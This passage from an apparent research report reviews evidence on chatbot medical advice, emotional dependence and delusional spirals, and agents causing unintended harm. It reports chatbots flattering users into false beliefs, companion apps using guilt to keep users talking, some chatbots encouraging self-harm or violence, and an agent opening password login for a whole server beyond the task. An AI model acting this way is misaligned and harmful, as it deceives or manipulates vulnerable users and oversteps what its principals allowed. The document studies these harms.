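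Finally, the user reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. They may overlook the important sentence, believe a mistake stated confidently or dismiss a correct warning. Even medical training doesn't prevent this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with a model's help, and the researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers were wrong. The help made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong.

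Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, and 12 had checked it against another source. People were less likely to act on information from chatbots than on information from search engines and health websites, but they were also less likely to verify it.

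*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, but not in food. The man, who had studied nutrition at college, experimented on himself by eating sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

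### A randomised trial with the public

A single case can't show how often advice goes wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the whole path from question to decision in a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

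The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, imagined that they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each person answered up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

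The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in at most 44.2 per cent.

heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group did better at naming relevant conditions, succeeding 47 per cent of the time. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all were right about 43 per cent of the time. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

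For a patient, knowing where to go for care matters more than knowing the name of the illness. People who used the chatbots did no better or worse at this than people who used the usual alternatives. The models themselves were also much worse at choosing the level of care than at naming the illness. Even with all the facts, they chose the wrong level in more than four cases out of ten.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the relevant conditions got lost.

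| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

A relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations on average, 26 percentage points below the models' performance alone. Participants' final answers were correct less often still, by at least another 34 points. Only about half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition led to a correct final answer.

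Because of this second loss, better models might not solve the problem. Suppose a model mentioned a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations, as often as it does when given the full scenario, and participants still carried half of those mentions into their answers. They would be right 47.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.5), about the same as the control group. A model that explained itself better might also raise the share of mentions that participants carried into their answers, but more medical knowledge alone wouldn't necessarily do so.

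Participants struggled to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Some of the drop from the models' suggestions to the participants' answers also comes from the scoring, because a shorter list is less likely to contain a relevant condition.

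The researchers then read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

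Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One later explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Others noticed a mistake and steered the model away from it. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify these failures but not to estimate how common each one is.

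The trial has other limits. Its participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, which removed the fear and urgency of a real illness. The written scenario also included facts that a real patient might not have noticed. Data collection ended in October 2024, so all three models are now old.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical ability with questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60 per cent. For several scenarios, however, a model scored over 80 per cent on the related exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenario itself.

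Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated, so developers could not predict how users would do simply by scaling down the model's exam score, for example by halving it.

Medical exam questions differ from the questions patients ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reprints a multiple-choice licensing question about a 46-year-old woman with double vision, which gives her pulse, blood pressure, recent weight loss and eye examination results. A patient is more likely to ask "How do you fix numbness?" In an exam question, somebody has already gathered the facts, and nobody has to act on the answer. The exam therefore tests only the model's part. A knowledgeable model and a sensible user can still be unreliable together, much as safe components can form an unsafe system.

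Simulated patients did much better than the human participants. Bean and colleagues gave each scenario to a second model, told it to play the patient, and had it consult one of the three chatbots. This seems like a better test because it includes a conversation. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent and chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time.

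The simulated patients were also far more uniform than real people. The researchers ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at this in one scenario than in another, real people did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship between how well simulated patients and real people did.

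The trial doesn't isolate the cause, but a model playing a patient probably reports what is in its scenario more fully and consistently than people do. Real people differ in what they think is worth mentioning, which is one of the things the test needs to measure. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's researchers, compared the need for tests with diverse, real users to the need for clinical trials of new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026).

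### Red teaming with ordinary questions

Draelos and colleagues evaluated only the chatbots' answers, but used realistic patient questions. They collected 222 requests for advice on internal medicine, women's health and children's health, based on common searches. They put each question to the public websites of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama in late 2024, which produced 888 answers. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was as good as a specialist's written reply.

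The researchers call this a red-teaming study, although nobody played an attacker. They entered each question verbatim, with no jailbreak or further instructions, so the actor was benign under Microsoft's ontology.

The physicians found 21.6 per cent of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5 per cent of Gemini's, 31.5 per cent of GPT-4o's and 43.2 per cent of Llama's. Problematic answers included poorly written and incomplete ones as well as dangerous ones. The physicians classed an answer as unsafe if following it could harm the patient. Unsafe answers ranged from 5 per cent of Claude's to about 13 per cent of GPT-4o's and Llama's.

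At these rates, even with Claude, 59 questions would give testers a 95 per cent chance of at least one unsafe answer, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of conversations. But a layperson might not notice that the answer is unsafe. Several chatbots, for instance, recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant.

The most common problem was that the chatbots didn't ask about the patient. When someone asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted the self-diagnosis and didn't consider that back pain can be a sign of early labour. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may contribute to such errors. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o didn't check whether the object was actually a button battery, which doctors would need to remove urgently. All four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the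 right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million Americans ask chatbots a medical question at least once a month, so a 5 per cent rate would mean over two million unsafe answers a month. This figure is rough. It could be too high because they deliberately chose requests for advice, which are riskier than general questions about a disease, or too low because many people ask more than one question a month. Only one physician assessed each question, and real users could have asked a follow-up. The estimate counts unsafe answers, not injuries, because the study didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice.

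A smaller study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. It collected 212 answers from a university competition with 34 participants. Physicians considered about 76 per cent of the answers valid and 67 per cent not harmful. But the organisers offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for bad answers.

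### What people would otherwise have done

An unsafe answer does more harm than good only if the person would have done better without it. Draelos and colleagues note that nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe written answers, but expect the rate to be far below 5 per cent because physicians know more about their patients. Many chatbot users, however, would not otherwise have asked a physician.

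People are not very good at judging their own symptoms. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople chose the right level of care between 47 and 62 per cent of the time. Searching the web seems to help little. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which few people changed their diagnosis or their decision about care after searching. The control group in the *Nature Medicine* trial is therefore a fairly low standard, which makes it more troubling that chatbot users didn't exceed it.

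*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people without access to health care. Among American adults who had used AI for health advice, 65 per cent gave quick information as a major reason and 36 per cent said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. A count of unsafe answers leaves out benefits such as an answer that leads an embarrassed person to see a doctor.

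Dedicated tools have produced better results than the general chatbots in the trial. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at the care patients sought as well as the care they intended to seek. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. In the study of historical triage errors, which used cases based on real patients who had been triaged wrongly, the symptom checker chose the right level of care 91 per cent of the time. But that figure measures the tool's accuracy, not the decisions of people using it.

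*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes from the *Nature Medicine* trial and related research that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or triage. That is sound advice for someone who can call a nurse or see a doctor promptly. The trial gives less reason to avoid a chatbot if the alternative is searching the web, because the chatbot and control groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

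There is also little evidence of actual injury. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which evaluators accepted only 31 per cent of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions about symptoms. It adds that the experiment did not measure how often people then missed a diagnosis or delayed treatment.

### Whether newer systems have narrowed the gap

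Newer chatbots avoid some of the old mistakes. In October 2026 Illingworth asked four of them the question about salt, and none suggested bromide. Their answers to that and other common health questions were good, but had omissions that a reader would have no way of noticing.

The way patients write still affects recent models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on 60 cases. Accuracy fell from 81.8 to 78.7 per cent when the researchers used patients' language and let the models answer freely. The drop was small, but where the description was sparse, the errors shifted towards recommending too little care. Since no patients took part, the result doesn't show what people would have done with the answers.

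The largest recent experiment with real users suggests that chatbots can make up for missing information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28 per cent more accurate.

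Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot's lists with those of clinicians who read the same conversations. For 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the chatbot was significantly more likely than the clinicians to include that diagnosis in its top five. The clinicians couldn't ask questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a consultation. It also doesn't show that participants made better decisions, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not the user's choice. Interviewing addresses the loss of information on the way to the model, but in the *Nature Medicine* trial the larger loss came after the information reached the model.

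Google also tested a chatbot in a primary care clinic in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). The chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and its patients were supervised, unlike someone using a chatbot alone at home.

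No published trial appears to compare the models of late 2026 alone, the same models used by members of the public, and a control group, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared AI assistance with internet search among 6,360 participants. The university appears not to have published the results, and because the trial ended in July 2025, they would apply only to older models.

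The Lahore University of Management Sciences trial *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* was recruiting in 2026. It compares a standard chatbot interface with a structured one designed to help people share their symptoms fully and interpret the advice correctly.

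## Dependence and false beliefs that build up over many conversations

Dependence and entrenched false beliefs usually take weeks or months to develop, whereas a wrong answer about a medicine can hurt someone in a single conversation. Researchers have studied these slower harms through experiments, surveys and users' chat logs. They disagree about how much of the harm chatbots cause, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots the most.

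### How the loop works

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. The chatbot replies that her feelings make sense, and she feels better. After the next quarrel she asks again, and this time she doesn't call the friend who would have told her she was being unfair. By the tenth quarrel she tells nobody but the chatbot, which has only her side of the story.

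Each step makes the next more likely. She looks for comfort or confirmation, the chatbot supplies it, and she returns more often and hears less from people who might disagree. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, similarly attributes the severe cases to feedback loops in which chatbots amplify early signs of vulnerability instead of helping the user reconnect with reality.

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user can strengthen a false belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a one in five chance (odds of 1 to 4) that he has discovered a new law of physics. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one, so he doubles the odds each time it praises his. After five rounds of praise the odds are 32 to 4, and he is 89 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have praised any theory, its praise was not evidence, and he should still put the chance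 at one in five. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation study in which sycophantic chatbots led even ideally rational users into delusions.

Training can strengthen the pattern across all users. Developers train models to produce replies that people rate highly, but a rating given right after a reply can't show whether the reply that pleased the user also did them good a month later. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) points to emerging evidence that models can exploit social cues, such as flattery and mirroring, to raise their ratings. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

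These harms can occur even if a company doesn't want its users to become dependent, but some products do seem to encourage dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, which are designed for continuing emotional relationships. When users tried to say goodbye, five of the apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people talking longer.

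### Why tests of single replies miss it

Each reply to the woman who quarrelled with her sister is unobjectionable on its own. Telling someone that her feelings make sense is often kind and sometimes right, and none of the replies contains abuse or dangerous instructions. Any harm comes from giving the same kind of reply a hundred times to someone who has stopped asking anyone else.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for this pattern in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They first removed transcripts that were only role-play. Annotators then marked signs of emotional overreliance, which the researchers define as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgement. At least one sign appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations but in only 9.8 per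 cent of users' messages, so a tester who read messages at random would mostly see ordinary chat.

Visible harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of the conversations, so most users who showed signs of overreliance showed no harm in the transcript. A safeguard that treated every sign as an emergency would interrupt many people who seemed to be fine. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of signs, and responding more strongly as they accumulate.

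Many tests are too short to detect such combinations. Morrin (2026) observes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*) that most safety evaluations score a single reply or the last reply of a brief scripted exchange. Newer tests often run for five turns, while harmful spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed also worked only with single exchanges.

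Morrin describes a 40-turn evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025, which tested responses to requests for instructions on suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversation lengthened, while the October version was more stable. A one-turn test would have missed much of this difference.

Longer test conversations can still miss cumulative harm if each reply is scored without the earlier ones. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 scenarios from 18 documented cases of severe harm and ran them on four models. According to a judging model, about 37 per cent of the replies it classified made the situation worse. The chatbots received the full conversation, but the researchers withheld the history from the judge so that it would assess each reply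 independently. The judge could therefore recognise a reply that encouraged a paranoid belief, but not harm that built up over twenty individually harmless replies.

*DelusionEval* instead used real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It cut the transcripts off at different points and had current chatbots continue the conversations. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. This method tests how a chatbot responds after a long history, but the person who wrote that history isn't there to react to the new reply.

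### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on dependence comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of the chatbot with one of three tasks.

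One version used text, another used a neutral, professional voice, and the third used a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some participants talked about whatever they liked. Others received a topic each day, either personal, such as what they were grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

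The table gives the main differences at the end of the study as regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting level. A positive number means more of the outcome. The coefficients in the first three rows are also adjusted for daily time with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | none reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
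| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | none reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily time with the chatbot | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The researchers assigned the voices and personal topics, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the last row can't show that longer use made people lonelier or more dependent. For example, a marriage failing that month might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

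Even the first three rows need careful interpretation. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day in conversation, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. If the voice led people to talk for longer, and longer conversations increased dependence, a comparison that holds time constant would leave out that part of the voice's effect. The apparent advantage of voice also faded with heavy use. Among people who spent more time in conversation each day, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

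Some results don't fit the simplest account of the loop, in which emotional warmth causes dependence. The more expressive voice did not make people more dependent than text did, and people given personal topics were less dependent than those who could discuss anything. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A person may come to depend on a chatbot by asking it for advice on everything, without treating it as a friend.

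But the study was a mild test of the loop. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Most had never used a companion chatbot, and dependence after the first week averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

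Phang and colleagues, who worked on the same project, also ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Most of the users they sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations. A small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, so an average across all users is a poor measure of that group.

### Attachment without a clear rise in dependence

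In a smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. They asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would.

Attachment rose by about 61 per cent in the active group and 28 per cent in the other, a difference of 33 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 64 points, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, and one described crying when it was time to say goodbye.

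Overall dependence did not differ between the groups. About 15 per cent of each had at least one of five symptoms at the end. But different symptoms rose significantly in each group. Withdrawal (distress without the chatbot) increased by 18 per cent among the active users, and loss of control (failing to cut down) increased by 18 per cent among the others.

The evidence that emotional use produces one kind of dependence and ordinary use another is weak. Withdrawal also rose by 16 per cent in the group that carried on as usual, although the rise was not statistically significant in that smaller group. In a direct comparison, neither symptom differed significantly between the two groups. The researchers also tracked 20 measures in each group, and with so many tests one or two would probably look significant by chance.

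There is stronger evidence that attachment can grow without a measurable rise in dependence, at least over five weeks. Fang and colleagues measured dependence partly as distress at separation, while Chandra and colleagues treated attachment, withdrawal and loss of control separately. Researchers who use "dependence" for different mixtures of these things can reach different conclusions about similar users.

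### What the Stanford team found in 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues, many of them at Stanford University, studied severe cases. From September 2025 to January 2026 they invited volunteers to share chat logs, through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion and kept those of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

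Researchers, including a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. The codes covered flattery, romantic interest, delusional statements, claims that the chatbot was sentient, and responses to thoughts of suicide or violence. A language model applied the codes to every message, and the researchers checked its labels against their own for 560 messages. The model's labels matched those of the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time.

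About 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2 per cent of chatbot messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Nine of the 19 logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant began using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

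Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages by one of the paper's counts and more than 80 per cent by another, but the category was broad. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages, which is plainly flattery. They restated what the user had said in 36.3 per cent, and this also counted as sycophancy, though a good listener might do the same.

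The logs are also consistent with a feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. When either of them expressed such interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been both more affectionate and more likely to continue.

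The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases according to the paper's main figure, although one passage gives 17 per cent.

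These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm users, because the team looked for people who had been harmed and kept only logs with signs of delusion. Researchers can use such a sample to study what chatbots wrote to people who became deluded, but to find out how many users become deluded, they would also need to know how many people used the same chatbots and stayed well.

The sample can't identify what causes delusions either, because it has no comparison group. Even if chatbots flattered users 80 per cent of the time in these logs, they might have flattered contented users just as often. Moore and colleagues describe their work as characterising these cases, and warn against using the codes to decide who is deluded. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has a larger collection but the same limitation. It covers 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, with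 delusions rated present in 102.

### How many users show signs of harm

Companies can see all of their users, so they can at least estimate what share of them is affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, which implies a total of about 700 million weekly users.

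ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. If the shares have stayed the same, they now amount to 1.8 million people a week for heightened attachment (0.0015 × 1.2 billion) and 840,000 for psychosis or mania. The true numbers may be lower because someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains.

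Detection is a bigger source of uncertainty. When a condition is rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can distort an estimate of how common it is. Let p be the true share of attached users, s the proportion of them that a detector catches, and e the proportion of other users it flags by mistake. The share of all users it flags is s·p + e·(1−p).

Suppose a detector flags 0.15 per cent of users as attached. If it catches half of the attached users and wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 others, the true share is about 0.20 per cent, or 2.4 million people. If it catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 14 in every 10,000 others, the true share is about 0.0125 per cent, or 150,000 people. These error rates are invented. In both cases the detector correctly leaves more than 99.8 per cent of unattached users unflagged, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 16.

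Real detectors make many such mistakes. In the Stanford study, human reviewers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged for violent thoughts. A model can mistake role-play for a sincere statement or miss a euphemism for suicide. Moore and colleagues advise caution about any proportion based on such labels and recommend manual checks and open methods.

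A perfect detector still wouldn't give the number of people harmed. Some attached users may be content, and some people with psychosis would have been ill even without ChatGPT. A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they don't, the total over a year could be much higher.

### Whether chatbots cause the distress

Heavy chatbot use is often associated with loneliness and distress. Chatbots may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. The first two effects could also reinforce each other.

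An article on a wellbeing app's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and greater loneliness predicted more use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people.

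Those studies establish the order of events better than a single survey can, but participants still chose how much to use a chatbot. The Character.AI study also lost 63 per cent of its participants, and its statistical correction for this works only if its assumptions about the missing people are right.

Several experiments have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for therapy, so the result may not apply to a general assistant or an app designed to keep people talking.

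A chatbot's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with, since it may be better than a waiting list but worse than another person. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 first-semester university students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, others talked to a supportive chatbot, and a control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games, and the word games were more habit-forming.

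In the most direct recent test of harm, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, November 2026). The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising.

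Zhao and colleagues assigned the break at random, so loneliness can't explain who took it. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give something up may expect to feel better. The study also provides little evidence about emotional dependence, since 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mainly for productivity. Their comments suggest a simpler mechanism, in which people without a chatbot asked others for help and so spent more time with them. Chatbots may therefore reduce human contact even when they don't comfort or flatter their users.

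Terms such as "addiction" go further than the evidence. A review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies did not show that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence points to plausible risks, and calls for long-term studies with suitable comparison groups.

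Trials that find small average effects can't rule out severe harm to a few people. If 0.07 per cent of participants developed psychosis or mania, a trial of 981 people would still have about a 50 per cent chance (0.9993^981) of including no such cases. Trials also tend to be short and supervised, while the severe cases involve months of use by someone on their own.

Chat logs can cover those months, but Morrin argues that they can't be used to determine a user's mental state. Two people may write similar messages even though one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. The most dangerous psychiatric patients are sometimes those who say least, while someone with very disorganised thoughts may pose no risk to anyone. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from friends can also do serious harm even if no message is alarming.

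Morrin therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue talking, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. Researchers could also invite patients to donate transcripts and, with their consent, link these to health records. Supervised experiments could then vary how sycophantic a chatbot is. They could also vary how it ends a conversation, because an abrupt refusal may itself harm someone in distress.

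Developers can change some chatbot behaviour before the dispute over cause is settled. *CoMPASS* simulates users who have cut themselves off from other people and depend almost entirely on a chatbot. Replies that encourage this isolation are bad for them, whether their loneliness led them to the chatbot or resulted from using it.

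## Accidental misuse by agents and developers

A chatbot harms people mainly through what they read and believe. An AI agent can also run commands, edit files and operate other programs, so an ordinary instruction can do damage before anyone has read the result. Developers can also cause accidents when they train these models, because training that makes a model more useful can weaken its safeguards.

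### How an ordinary request becomes damage

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to set up a restricted account on a server so that a contractor can log in remotely and open a single folder. The contractor will use a password, while everyone else logs in with a cryptographic key, which is far harder to guess. The administrator doesn't tell the agent not to change the other accounts, because a human colleague wouldn't need to be told.

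The agent opens the file that controls remote login and allows passwords for the whole server, although it could have allowed them for only the contractor's new account. The contractor can now log in, so the job looks finished. But every account on the server now accepts a password, and anyone on the internet can try to guess one.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a leading commercial agent make essentially this mistake after they slightly reworded a standard test task. They argue that an instruction is always an imperfect stand-in for what the user wants. To close the gap completely, the administrator would have to list every rule and expectation that applies to the server, which would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

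The agent therefore has to guess some of the constraints, and its permissions determine how much harm a wrong guess can cause. If the agent had been unable to change settings for the whole machine, its command would have failed. Limits on deletion and changes to settings don't prevent every accident. An agent that can only read a calendar and send messages might still reveal a medical appointment.

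### Searching for harm with harmless instructions

Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit, a method for finding such failures before users do, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe action that departs from what the user wanted, even though the instruction is benign and nobody has tampered with the agent's environment. This excludes behaviour caused by harmful requests or by instructions hidden in web pages.

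The definition also excludes plain mistakes, such as when an agent correctly works out that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". The exclusion doesn't apply to an agent that changes the login settings for a whole machine because it has misread the task. Jones and colleagues expect more capable agents to make fewer plain mistakes, so they concentrate on failures to understand or respect what the user wants.

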